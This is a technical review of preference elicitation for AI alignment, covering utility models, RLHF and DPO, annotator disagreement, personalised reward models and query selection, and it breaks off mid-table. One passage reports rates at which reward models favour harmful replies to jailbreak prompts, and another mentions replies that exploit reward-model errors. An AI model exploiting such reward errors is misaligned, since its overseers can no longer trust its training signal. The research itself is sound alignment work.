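# Eliciting many-sided human preferences for AI alignment: choosing, writing and generating the questions, and what the answers can support

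## What it means to elicit a preference with many dimensions

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, and recording the answers in a form that another person or a machine can act on. Decision analysts and market researchers worked on it for decades before language models existed. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, the questions are about the system's behaviour. For example, a person reads two replies and picks the better one, or describes in a few sentences how an assistant should treat them. These preferences usually have several dimensions. People want more than one thing from a reply, the things they want conflict, and two people who want the same things can still disagree about which should take priority.

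### An assistant and a user

An assistant's replies can differ in helpfulness, caution and brevity. Suppose a user asks whether the rice she cooked two days ago is still good to eat. Reply A tells her in two sentences how to check the rice and reheat it. Reply B is longer, explains how rice can cause food poisoning, and advises her to throw it away if she left it out of the fridge. She knows at once which reply she prefers, but she would be guessing if the assistant asked her to divide 100 points among helpfulness, caution and brevity according to how much each matters to her.

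Several earlier methods for personalising a language model need the user's priorities as numbers, which users may struggle to give precisely. In *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) instead ask users for comparisons and infer the numbers from their answers.

Helpfulness, caution and brevity are *attributes* of a reply. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) defines an attribute as a scale for measuring how far an option achieves an objective. Each reply therefore needs a score on each attribute before any arithmetic can begin. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, reply A scores 8 for helpfulness, 3 for caution and 7 for brevity, while reply B scores 6, 9 and 4.

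*Weights* are numbers that say how much each attribute counts for this user. None is negative and together they add up to one. The *utility* of a reply is the sum of weight times score:

$$u_w = w_1 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + w_2 \cdot \text{caution} + w_3 \cdot \text{brevity}$$

A user with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives reply A a utility of 4.8 + 0.6 + 1.4 = 6.8 and reply B a utility of 6.2, so she leans towards A. Adding these terms assumes that the attributes are independent of one another in certain ways. A *query* is one question put to the person, in this case "A or B?".

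### One answer, worked through

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility. They misread, they hesitate between replies that are nearly as good as each other, they change their minds. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between their utilities:

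$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_w(A) - u_w(B))}}$$

The noise parameter β measures how reliable the answers are. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either reply. As β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the reply with the higher utility approaches 1. In between, she errs most often when the two replies are close in utility.

The assistant doesn't know the user's weights, so it assigns a probability to each set of weights she might have. These probabilities are called the *prior* before she answers a question and the *posterior* afterwards. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has only three possibilities: the user puts most weight on helpfulness, on caution or on brevity. The assistant starts by treating them as equally likely. β is 1, and the user chooses reply B.

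| Weights (helpfulness, caution, brevity) | Prior | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing B | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.333 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 0.354 | 0.118 | 0.23 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.333 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 0.931 | 0.310 | 0.60 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.333 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 0.269 | 0.090 | 0.17 |

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each prior probability by the chance that such a user would have given this answer, then divides the three products by their total, 0.518, so that they add up to one. A single answer has raised the probability of the "caution" user from one in three to three in five. It has hardly separated the other two, since both would probably have picked A. To separate them, the assistant needs to offer a pair of replies in which one is more helpful and the other is shorter. The posterior then becomes the prior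 for the next query.

β determines how far one answer moves the probabilities. With β at 0.25 instead of 1, the same choice moves them only to 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28, because a less reliable person might well have picked B by accident. The system has to assume or estimate β, and too high a value makes the system overconfident.

Real systems use more than three candidate sets of weights. Oh and colleagues start with a uniform prior over every set of non-negative weights that adds up to one. They can't tabulate infinitely many candidates, so they approximate the posterior by drawing random samples from it.

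### Low cost and good predictions

What counts as doing this well? Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put two aims into one quantity. The person's answers, whatever their form, make up a *specification* $s$. From it a learning method builds a predictor $\hat f(s)$ of the judgments $f$ that the person would make. A good elicitation method keeps the following small, on average over people:

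$$\alpha \cdot C(s) + \lambda \cdot A(f, \hat f(s))$$

$C$ is the specification cost, the person's time and mental effort, which Li and colleagues suggest could be approximated by the number of words typed. $A$ is the disagreement between predictor and person, averaged over new cases. The coefficients α and λ set the relative weights of effort and disagreement. (Li and colleagues write β for the second coefficient; this report uses λ to avoid a clash with the noise parameter.) For the user with the rice, $C$ might be the number of pairs she has to read and $A$ the share of later pairs in which the assistant guesses her choice wrongly. In their experiments, Li and colleagues gave every participant the same five minutes and compared how well the resulting predictors agreed with the person, so they did not have to choose α and λ. They asked about effort separately, and participants reported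 that answering a model's questions took no more mental effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples.

The formula scores predictions of choices, not the weights themselves. That's sensible, because some errors in the weights do no harm. If the assistant can only produce short replies, her weight on brevity doesn't affect which reply is best. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a paper about planning a sequence of questions, adds that an optimal decision usually needs only part of a person's preferences, and that a system can ignore information when the improvement to the decision wouldn't justify the effort of obtaining it.

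Li and colleagues classify methods of obtaining a specification along two axes. The first is whether the method is interactive, adapting its questions to the person's answers, or passive, collecting all the input at once. The second is whether the person judges examples or writes free text.

| | Examples | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Labelling: the person labels a set of examples and a model learns from them | Prompting: the person writes a description of what they want |
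| **Interactive** | Active learning: the system picks each next example from a fixed pool, going by the labels so far | Generated questions: a language model writes each next question after reading the answers so far |

With passive methods, the person has to foresee what will be unclear. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone says they enjoy reading about tennis. They may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, but a passive method doesn't prompt them to say which. An active learning system can ask, but only through examples that somebody has already collected. Li and colleagues found the fourth cell empty and proposed *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) to fill it. The boundaries between the cells are a little loose. In one of GATE's three kinds of question, the language model invents an example for the person to label, so the question is an example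 even though the person may answer at any length. The choice between replies A and B belongs in the active learning cell if the assistant picks the pair from existing replies, but is closer to the fourth cell if it writes the replies for the purpose.

### How preference data train language models

Most of the preference data that shape language models come from annotators, people who judge model outputs for a developer, usually by comparing two replies to the same prompt. A *reward model* learns from these judgments to score replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual way to build one, which is to replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then adjust the whole model until the Bradley–Terry formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible. In the simplest version, this is the calculation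 from the rice example, except that the features are the network's internal numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B) instead of three named attributes, and one set of weights serves all the annotators. Adding ten points to every reply's score would not change the fit, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers first fine-tune the language model on replies that people wrote as demonstrations, then train the reward model, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. The last stage maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its fine-tuned starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and optimising it too hard can produce replies that score well because of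 its errors.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but changes what goes into it. As Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, writes it out, the score of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

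where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model it started from, and β is now a constant of the training method. A reply scores high if training has made it more probable. Fitting these scores to the annotators' choices therefore changes the language model directly, in one stage. The data are the same pairs as before, and everything that pooling loses in a reward model it loses here too.

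### What a single score leaves out

A single score for each reply combines its attributes using fixed weights. Two replies can get the same score for different reasons, one because it is cautious and the other because it is brief, so a new user can't tell from the score which one suits her. If the system keeps a separate score for each attribute, it can apply her own weights without collecting new judgments of the replies.

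Averaging over people does more damage. Suppose two annotators compare replies A and B, one with the caution weights from the table and one with the brevity weights. The first chooses A with probability 0.07, the second with probability 0.73. Across both annotators, A wins 40% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 fits this with a score difference of about 0.4 in favour of B. Neither person has that preference, since the first favours B by 2.6 and the second favours A by 1.0. Two people who both mildly prefer B could produce the same 40%, and always showing them B would be reasonable. Here, always showing B would regularly give the second annotator the reply she doesn't want.

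Annotators agree on only 63–73% of comparisons in three well-known collections of preference data, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), which attributes most of the disagreement to real differences between individuals. Standard reward modelling turns a split vote into a single majority label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains that this practice assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. But if two people weigh the dimensions differently, there is no single true signal to recover. The same paper also questions whether every annotation expresses a preference, so differences in values may not explain all of the 27–37% disagreement.

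Keeping more information about the votes helps somewhat. A developer can train on the proportion of votes instead of the majority, which at least preserves the 40%. Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each reply, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* notes that different combinations of the two can produce identical choice probabilities, which makes the variance hard to interpret. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) identifies the problem I would fix first, which is that the pooled data don't record who answered, and each person may have answered only once. Many comparisons from one person would recover her utilities, up to a constant, but a developer with one comparison each from many unlabelled people can't even sort them into groups. A system therefore has to ask a user several questions to learn that user's weights.

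### Earlier work on the same problem

The additive formula came from multi-attribute utility theory. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) was the manuscript of what became the theory's standard book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Analysts elicited preferences by interviewing the decision maker. For his doctorate, Keeney assessed the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance the risk of running short against the risk of blood going out of date. He considered putting a decision maker's preferences into numbers the weakest link in decision analysis.

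Market researchers needed the same information from hundreds or thousands of people, who would not sit through such an interview. They turned to conjoint analysis, which grew out of a theoretical paper by Luce and Tukey in 1964 and reached the marketing journals with Green and Rao in 1971. Respondents judge whole products, and the analyst infers from those judgments how much they value each feature. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes a study of credit cards with 12 attributes and 186,624 possible cards. A designed set of 64 cards was enough to estimate the separate effect of every feature, and each respondent saw eight. In the 1980s, Johnson's adaptive conjoint analysis used a computer to vary the later pairs respondents compared according to their earlier answers.

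Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, brought a prior and a posterior over utility functions to preference elicitation. They studied prenatal testing, where clinicians often applied one "universal" utility function to all patients and so recommended testing to every woman over 35. Their method instead learned a prior from other patients' recorded utilities, asked whichever question had the highest value of information (the expected improvement in the final decision), and stopped once the expected loss from stopping fell below a threshold. In a test on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, using a model with 108 outcomes, the method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. The sample was small, and the worst case took 16 questions.

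*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) applies the same scheme to language models. It uses one person's pairwise choices to compute a posterior over the weights that person places on a fixed set of reward dimensions. The posterior mean sets the proportions for merging several specialist models into one for that person, and the posterior's spread shows how uncertain those proportions are.

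## How the dimensions are represented and where they come from

The rice example scored each reply for helpfulness, caution and brevity, then added up the weighted scores. That works only if those three attributes cover what the user cares about and a weighted sum can express her preferences, and either condition can fail. More flexible formulas exist, but they have more unknowns, so a system needs more answers to estimate them.

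### When addition is legitimate

Take some of the attributes and hold all the others fixed. If a person ranks the options the same way whatever the fixed levels are, decision analysts call the chosen attributes *preferentially independent* of the rest. If this is true of every possible selection, the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. Suppose at least three attributes matter to the person, and some technical conditions hold, chiefly that a large enough change in one attribute can make up for a change in another. Then mutual preferential independence holds exactly when a sum can represent her preferences:

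$$v(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n)$$

With only two attributes the theorem needs a further condition, which Luce and Tukey supplied in their 1964 paper.

The terms $v_i$ can be curves. For example, cutting a reply from 400 words to 300 may be worth more to a reader than cutting it from 200 to 100. A formula with one weight per attribute adds the assumption that each extra point on a scale is worth as much as the one before. A designer can sometimes make this true by choosing a suitable scale, such as brevity as readers perceive it instead of word count.

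An additive utility requires a stricter condition when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose half of one assistant's replies are both helpful and cautious and the other half are neither, while half of a second assistant's replies are only helpful and the other half are only cautious. An additive utility ranks the two assistants equal because each attribute appears equally often in both, but many people would prefer one to the other.

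Independence is likely to fail for caution, because people mostly want caution when something could go wrong. Suppose a careful reply (caution 9, brevity 3) and a short one (caution 3, brevity 8) are equally helpful. A user prefers the careful reply when she asks whether she can combine two painkillers, but the short one when she asks what year a film came out. If the riskiness of the request is treated as a further attribute, caution and brevity are not preferentially independent of it. The painkiller choice requires $6w_{\text{caution}} > 5w_{\text{brevity}}$ and the film choice requires the opposite, so no fixed weights fit both. Giving riskiness its own weight doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to the scores of both replies to a request.

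### Interactions, thresholds and free-form functions

One fix is to multiply caution by the riskiness of the request, $r$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.5 on $r \times$ caution and 0.3 on brevity, the careful reply scores 1.5 higher than the other when $r = 1$ and 1.5 lower when $r = 0$, and the preference switches at $r = 0.5$.

A *generalised additive* utility extends this idea. It's a sum of terms, each depending on a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap:

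$$u(x) = \sum_k u_k(x_{S_k})$$

Here $S_k$ is the $k$-th group. If every group contains one attribute, this is the ordinary additive formula. If one group contains all the attributes, the formula can express any preference, but we can't infer anything about one combination of levels from what we learn about another. The useful groupings are between these extremes, and choosing one requires knowing which attributes interact.

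A model with one weight for each of ten attributes has 10 unknowns. Adding a product term for each of the 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs raises that to 55, but a designer who knows that only caution and riskiness interact needs just 11 unknowns. The answer to a two-way choice carries at most one bit, and telling apart eight possible values of an unknown takes three bits. A system therefore needs at least 30 answers for the 10 weights and 165 for the 55 unknowns, even if the answers are noiseless and the questions are perfectly chosen.

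Thresholds break the additive formula differently. Suppose a parent rejects any reply to a medical question that scores below 4 for caution, however helpful or short it is. No gain elsewhere can make up for the shortfall, which violates the compensation condition above. A very large weight on caution is a poor substitute for the threshold. For a reply with caution 4 and nothing else to beat one with caution 3 and full marks for helpfulness and brevity, the weight on caution has to exceed 0.91. With that weight, a reply scoring 8 for caution always beats one scoring 7, which the parent didn't want. An explicit threshold adds only one unknown per attribute, though it can be hard to find. The system can't locate it by comparing replies that all clear it, so it has to show the parent at least one reply that falls short.

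A *Gaussian process* does without a fixed formula. It assumes that replies with similar scores have similar utilities, and a function called a kernel defines "similar":

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Each length $\ell_i$ is how far attribute $i$ has to change before the utility changes much, and $s$ sets the overall size of the variation. This model can learn the painkiller pattern without anyone specifying the interaction. It also gives wide uncertainty for replies unlike any the person has judged, which helps in choosing the next query. But it learns mostly about replies similar to those she has judged, and with 10 attributes those can be far apart. Even three levels per attribute give 59,049 combinations.

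| Model for 10 attributes | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| One weight per attribute | 10 |
| Weights, plus a threshold for each attribute | 20 |
| Weights, plus a product term for every pair | 55 |
| Five levels per attribute with free values, no interactions | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Five levels per attribute with free values, all pairwise interactions | 40 + 45 × 16 = 760 |
| Gaussian process | 11 kernel settings, plus a utility for every option compared |

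Requiring the weights to sum to one removes one unknown from each of the first three rows. Only differences in utility matter, so in the rows with five levels, one level of each attribute can serve as zero, which leaves four unknowns per attribute.

### What fixed weights cannot reach

Linear weights have another limit, which appears when a system uses them to choose or train for the best option. Three replies have these scores:

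| Reply | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 1 |
| L | 4 | 4 |
| M | 1 | 9 |

K, L and M are all on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one attribute without losing on another. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on caution, K gets $1 + 8w$, M gets $9 - 8w$ and L always gets 4. The better of K and M never scores below 5, so L never has the highest score, whatever the value of $w$.

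*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains this geometrically. On a plot of caution against helpfulness, replies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum moves this line outwards until it last touches an available reply. That reply must be on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around the points. L lies inside this outline, behind the line from K to M, so no choice of weights can select it.

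If the user's utility is a weighted sum, she loses nothing, because L was never her favourite. But if she wants a reply that is tolerable on both counts and would pick L over either extreme, a linear model has to treat those choices as mistakes. With β = 1, the model gives at most a 7% chance that she picks L over K and also over M, whatever the weights.

Other ways of combining scores can select L. *Tchebycheff scalarisation* measures how far each option falls short of the best available score on each attribute, then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best available score here is 9 on both attributes. With equal weights, L's largest weighted shortfall is 2.5, against 4 for K and M. The *ε-constraint method* maximises one attribute while requiring a minimum on the others. If caution must be at least 3, L is the most helpful reply left. *SURF* (2026) lists both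 among the standard methods, but it keeps weighted scalarisation and adjusts the weights so that the solutions spread evenly along the front.

Even so, linear weights remain common in language model training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most studies in the field reduce several rewards to one number, some with static linear weights and others with Tchebycheff variants or weights that change during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* changes the weights during training and claims that this can approximate solutions in regions that static weights miss. Part of the explanation is that algorithms that trace the entire front require too much computation for fine-tuning models with billions of parameters, according to *One Model for All* (2026).

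### Attributes with names

All of these formulas need a list of attributes, and the simplest way to get one is to have a designer write it. Anyone can then inspect the list, which might contain helpfulness, caution and brevity, and object to it or set a weight by hand. But the list may leave out something a user cares about, and the system can then misread her choices. Suppose a user dislikes jokes, the list has no entry for humour, and the joking replies happen to be shorter. She keeps choosing the longer replies, so the system concludes that she dislikes brevity. That conclusion predicts her choices as long as the shorter replies are the ones with jokes, but fails when she is offered a short reply without them.

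A language model can instead write the list of dimensions, making a new one for each person and topic. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriFy, a system that asks people what they value in a set of texts and turns their answers into Python functions that each compute one attribute. In the study, 32 participants built attributes for student essays using both AttriFy and an ordinary language model chat with access to the same function generator. They accepted 88% of the proposed functions in AttriFy and 91% in the chat.

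The functions were cruder than those rates suggest. When Holter and colleagues ran them on 200 essays, 63% relied on fixed word lists and another 26% on surface statistics, and 38% returned zero for more than half of the essays. A function named for creativity may only count words. Participants could read a description of each function and see its values in a table, so their high acceptance is weak evidence that an attribute measures what they meant. Having a language model score each essay directly would avoid the word lists but make it harder to check what the score measures.

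Lists from a language model can also contain the same attribute twice. Among the accepted attributes, the ordinary chat produced 2.1 near-duplicates per participant, compared with 0.8 for AttriFy, which generated functions only once a description was specific. Duplicates are a problem for a system that estimates weights, because if two attributes always have the same score, a person's choices can determine the sum of their weights but not each weight separately.

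### One name, several meanings

Even a well-chosen name can be ambiguous, whichever kind of list it comes from. Holter and colleagues call an attribute *soft* if its description allows several valid interpretations. For example, "originality" in essays could refer to ideas, style or structure, and scores for these would rank the essays differently.

One study tested whether people interpret the same description of an essay quality differently. The 62 participants retained each read 10 of 50 descriptions and wrote a sentence explaining how they would interpret or measure each one. Two coders then grouped the explanations that would pick out the same essays. Afterwards, the participants learned what softness meant and rated 10 other descriptions for it. Descriptions rated softer had also drawn more distinct interpretations from the other participants, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The coders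 disagreed a lot about which explanations belonged together. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, was 0.24. However, the number of distinct interpretations they counted differed by at most one for 70% of the descriptions. The study therefore supports the claim that some descriptions have more meanings than others, but it doesn't establish what those meanings are.

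If a user and the system mean different things by a dimension, the system can infer the wrong weights. In the rice example, the system gave reply A a 3 for caution and reply B a 9, because B warned about food poisoning. Another user might take "caution" to mean not alarming people beyond what the evidence supports, and would give A the 9 and B the 3. Caution matters most to her, with a weight of 0.6 against 0.2 for each of the other two dimensions. On her own scores, A has a utility of 8.4 and B 3.8, so she almost certainly picks A. The system interprets her choice using its own scores, so it lowers its probability that caution matters most to her from one in three to about one in twenty. More comparisons of the same sort would make it more confident in this wrong conclusion.

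Asking her what she means sometimes helps. When Holter and colleagues showed participants written dialogues in which each turn made a description more precise, softness ratings fell by an average of 1.94 points on a five-point scale. Dialogues in which the speaker later contradicted an earlier statement ended up softer than they began. In real conversations with AttriFy, the system's own estimate of softness rose after 46% of follow-up answers and fell after 48%. One participant kept adding requirements about evidence and peer review, and each addition made the criterion harder to compute. Questionnaire ratings of how well people could express their intent did not differ significantly between AttriFy and the ordinary chat.

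### Pooling people with different weights

The remaining source of dimensions is other people's answers. A developer who already has thousands of comparisons can look for patterns in them and name those patterns later, if at all. It helps to know first what a single reward model learns from the same data when it is trained without information about who gave each answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answered this precisely. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the answers but is not among the model's inputs. An annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are her mood and the instructions she was following. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score. Under those conditions, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula ranks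 the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability of winning against the options in the pool:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \text{ over } b)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the pool of options, and an option counts as winning half the time against itself. The name comes from an old voting rule that ranks candidates in the same order. A developer who trains a reward model on pooled comparisons is therefore combining people's preferences by this voting rule, usually without having chosen it.

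The Borda count does not reflect how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading an irrelevant paragraph, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they learn how to pay for college. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

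It's tempting to read this as majority rule, but the Borda count can go against the majority as well. Consider two groups of annotators and three replies:

| | Reply F | Reply G | Reply H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of annotators | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 40% of annotators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

F beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons and has by far the highest average utility. The reward model still ranks G first, because G wins every comparison with H. If the developer removes H from the pool, F comes first. The order of F and G therefore depends on whether annotators also judged a reply that none of them likes best. Annotators can also gain by lying under this rule. If the 60% who prefer F claimed to prefer H to G, G's count would fall to 0.43 and F would win.

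Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling people's comparisons still produces the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, as with ordinary random error. Differences in weights rarely meet this condition. For example, people who disagree about caution will disagree strongly about very cautious replies and hardly at all about the rest. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which option somebody prefers but not by how much.

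Hidden context can also come from the developer. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged half of the reply pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and a model trained on both halves isn't given the standard used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this data on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of these prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4%, and the one trained on both did so for 25.1%.

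Their remedy was a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide distribution signals that hidden context matters for that reply. Ranking replies by a near-worst score, the 1st percentile, instead of the average cut one version's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The distributions show that people or standards disagree about a reply, but not which side a given user is on.

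### Dimensions learned from many people's answers

To place a user, the model needs to know which answers came from the same person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everybody's reward is a weighted sum of the same few *base functions*, and learn both the functions and the weights from the data. The reward of user $i$ for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

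$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j \, \phi^j(x, y)$$

The base functions $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^J$ are the outputs of one neural network and are the same for all users. Each user has their own weights $\lambda_i$, which can be negative, unlike the weights in the rice example. Choices again follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Fitting starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. Each filled cell records which reply the user chose. Under the model, the table of underlying reward differences is the product of two much thinner tables, $\Lambda^\top \Phi$, which hold the users' weights and the base functions' values for each pair. Adjusting both at once is unstable because the best value of each depends on the other, and the search can end in many poor solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore first apply singular value decomposition to the raw choices,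 a standard method for finding the thin tables whose product is closest to a given table. They then refine the result by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large user weights. Leaving out either this starting point or the penalty made the results vary more between training runs.

Once the base functions are fixed, a new user only has to answer a few comparisons between replies that the system generates for this purpose. Ordinary logistic regression then estimates the user's $J$ weights.

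The base functions themselves are not unique. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$\Lambda^\top \Phi = (\Lambda^\top T^{-1})(T \Phi)$$

so a different set of functions with correspondingly different weights predicts exactly the same choices. Suppose that one solution has helpfulness $h$ and caution $c$ as its axes, and a user with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Another solution has the axes $h + c$ and $h - c$, and gives her the weights 0.5 and 0.1. Her reward for every reply is the same, because 0.5(h + c) + 0.1(h − c) = 0.6h + 0.4c. No amount of choice data can favour one solution over the other. The penalty on large weights limits their size, but rotating the axes leaves the penalty unchanged, so it does not settle the direction. The data determine the space of preferences, and the axes within it are partly an accident of the fitting.

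An axis therefore may not match anything a person would name. To name the axes afterwards, Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the replies that scored highest and lowest on each one and asked it to describe the contrast. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", resemble some of the seven attributes used to generate the data. That is encouraging, but a label based on the extremes may describe the middle poorly. Letting users correct the model through further comparisons is safer than offering them a slider with that label.

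Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six base functions on one dataset, with 40 answers per user. Extra functions can capture finer differences between people, but each adds another weight to estimate for every new user.

The method's main practical difficulty is that it needs several people to judge the same pairs, and few datasets have this overlap. With only one judge per pair, the system cannot separate the effect of the pair from the effect of the person. PRISM, a collection of judgments from about 1,500 people around the world, lacks the overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgments from language models playing the part of users. Dimensions learned from such data reflect the range of preferences a language model can simulate, which may be narrower than the range among real people.

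### Variational preference learning

An earlier method dropped the assumption that weights multiply base functions. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a short list of numbers, $z$, and train a network to score replies given $z$. A second network, the *encoder*, reads a handful of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over her $z$. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean, and they can affect the reward in any way the network can learn. Training maximises

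$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - \kappa \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons from user $h$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is a fixed bell-shaped prior. The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choice $y$ between options $s_A$ and $s_B$. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, which discourages it from reading too much into a few answers.

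Because the encoder outputs a distribution, the system can choose which comparisons to show. Poddar and colleagues selected the set of comparisons whose answers would give the most information about $z$, and their system reached the same performance with half as many comparisons. This widely quoted result comes from simulated control tasks with simulated users, and they suggested only that the technique might transfer to language models.

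Their language experiments tested how well a model could predict users' choices. They built artificial users from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored replies on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each user always preferred the reply that scored higher on one particular attribute. The researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two types of user, a model based on GPT-2 predicted 75% of choices correctly, against 50% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%.

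These gains have not held up well in later tests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the method on data with the same two and four user types, using two sizes of Llama 3. On the four-type data the encoder ended up producing the same output for every user, in both models and at all three values of κ that they tried. Accuracy with the smaller model was 57.0%, no better than the 57.1% of a single reward model. On the two-type data the encoder did distinguish between users at some settings, but even then accuracy was only about 0.1 percentage points above the single reward model's. (The percentages are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues, whose single reward model was at chance on two types, while Kim and Kim's reached 62%.)

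Statisticians call this failure *posterior collapse*. The scoring network receives the full text of both replies and can predict a fair share of choices without $z$. Early in training $z$ is noisy, so the network learns to ignore it, and the encoder can then reduce its penalty to zero by returning the prior for everyone. The result is a pooled reward model, with the problems that Siththaranjan and colleagues described.

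Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in all of a user's comparisons, which creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes. A working encoder flips the sign of the average $z$ for this user, while a collapsed one gives both users the same $z$. To prevent collapse, they penalise the encoder during training when the flip doesn't occur, and they also change the form of the distribution and how the scoring network uses $z$. With these changes, none of their runs collapsed, and accuracy on the four-type data rose to about 62%. The users in that data were still artificial and each cared about a single attribute, so the result provides little evidence about people who trade several attributes against each other.

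The encoder can also fail in tasks that don't involve language. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that the encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated control environments, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen. The paper classifies this as posterior collapse, but a collapsed encoder runs normally and ignores the user. Invalid numbers are a different fault and easier to notice, because a collapsed encoder still returns a plausible $z$ for every user.

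## Choosing the next comparison

A system with a posterior over a user's weights and a pool of candidate pairs needs a rule for choosing which pair to show her next. Such systems usually score every pair and ask about the one with the highest score. Different scoring rules can select different pairs, even on a very small problem.

Suppose an assistant considers four sets of weights equally likely and can ask one of two questions, P or Q. In P, the first reply is one point more helpful than the second, one point less cautious and equally brief. In Q, the first reply is one point more helpful, equally cautious and one point less brief. The attribute differences, written $x$, are (1, −1, 0) for P and (1, 0, −1) for Q. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives the first reply's lead in utility.

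| Candidate | Weights (helpfulness, caution, brevity) | First reply's lead in P | First reply's lead in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
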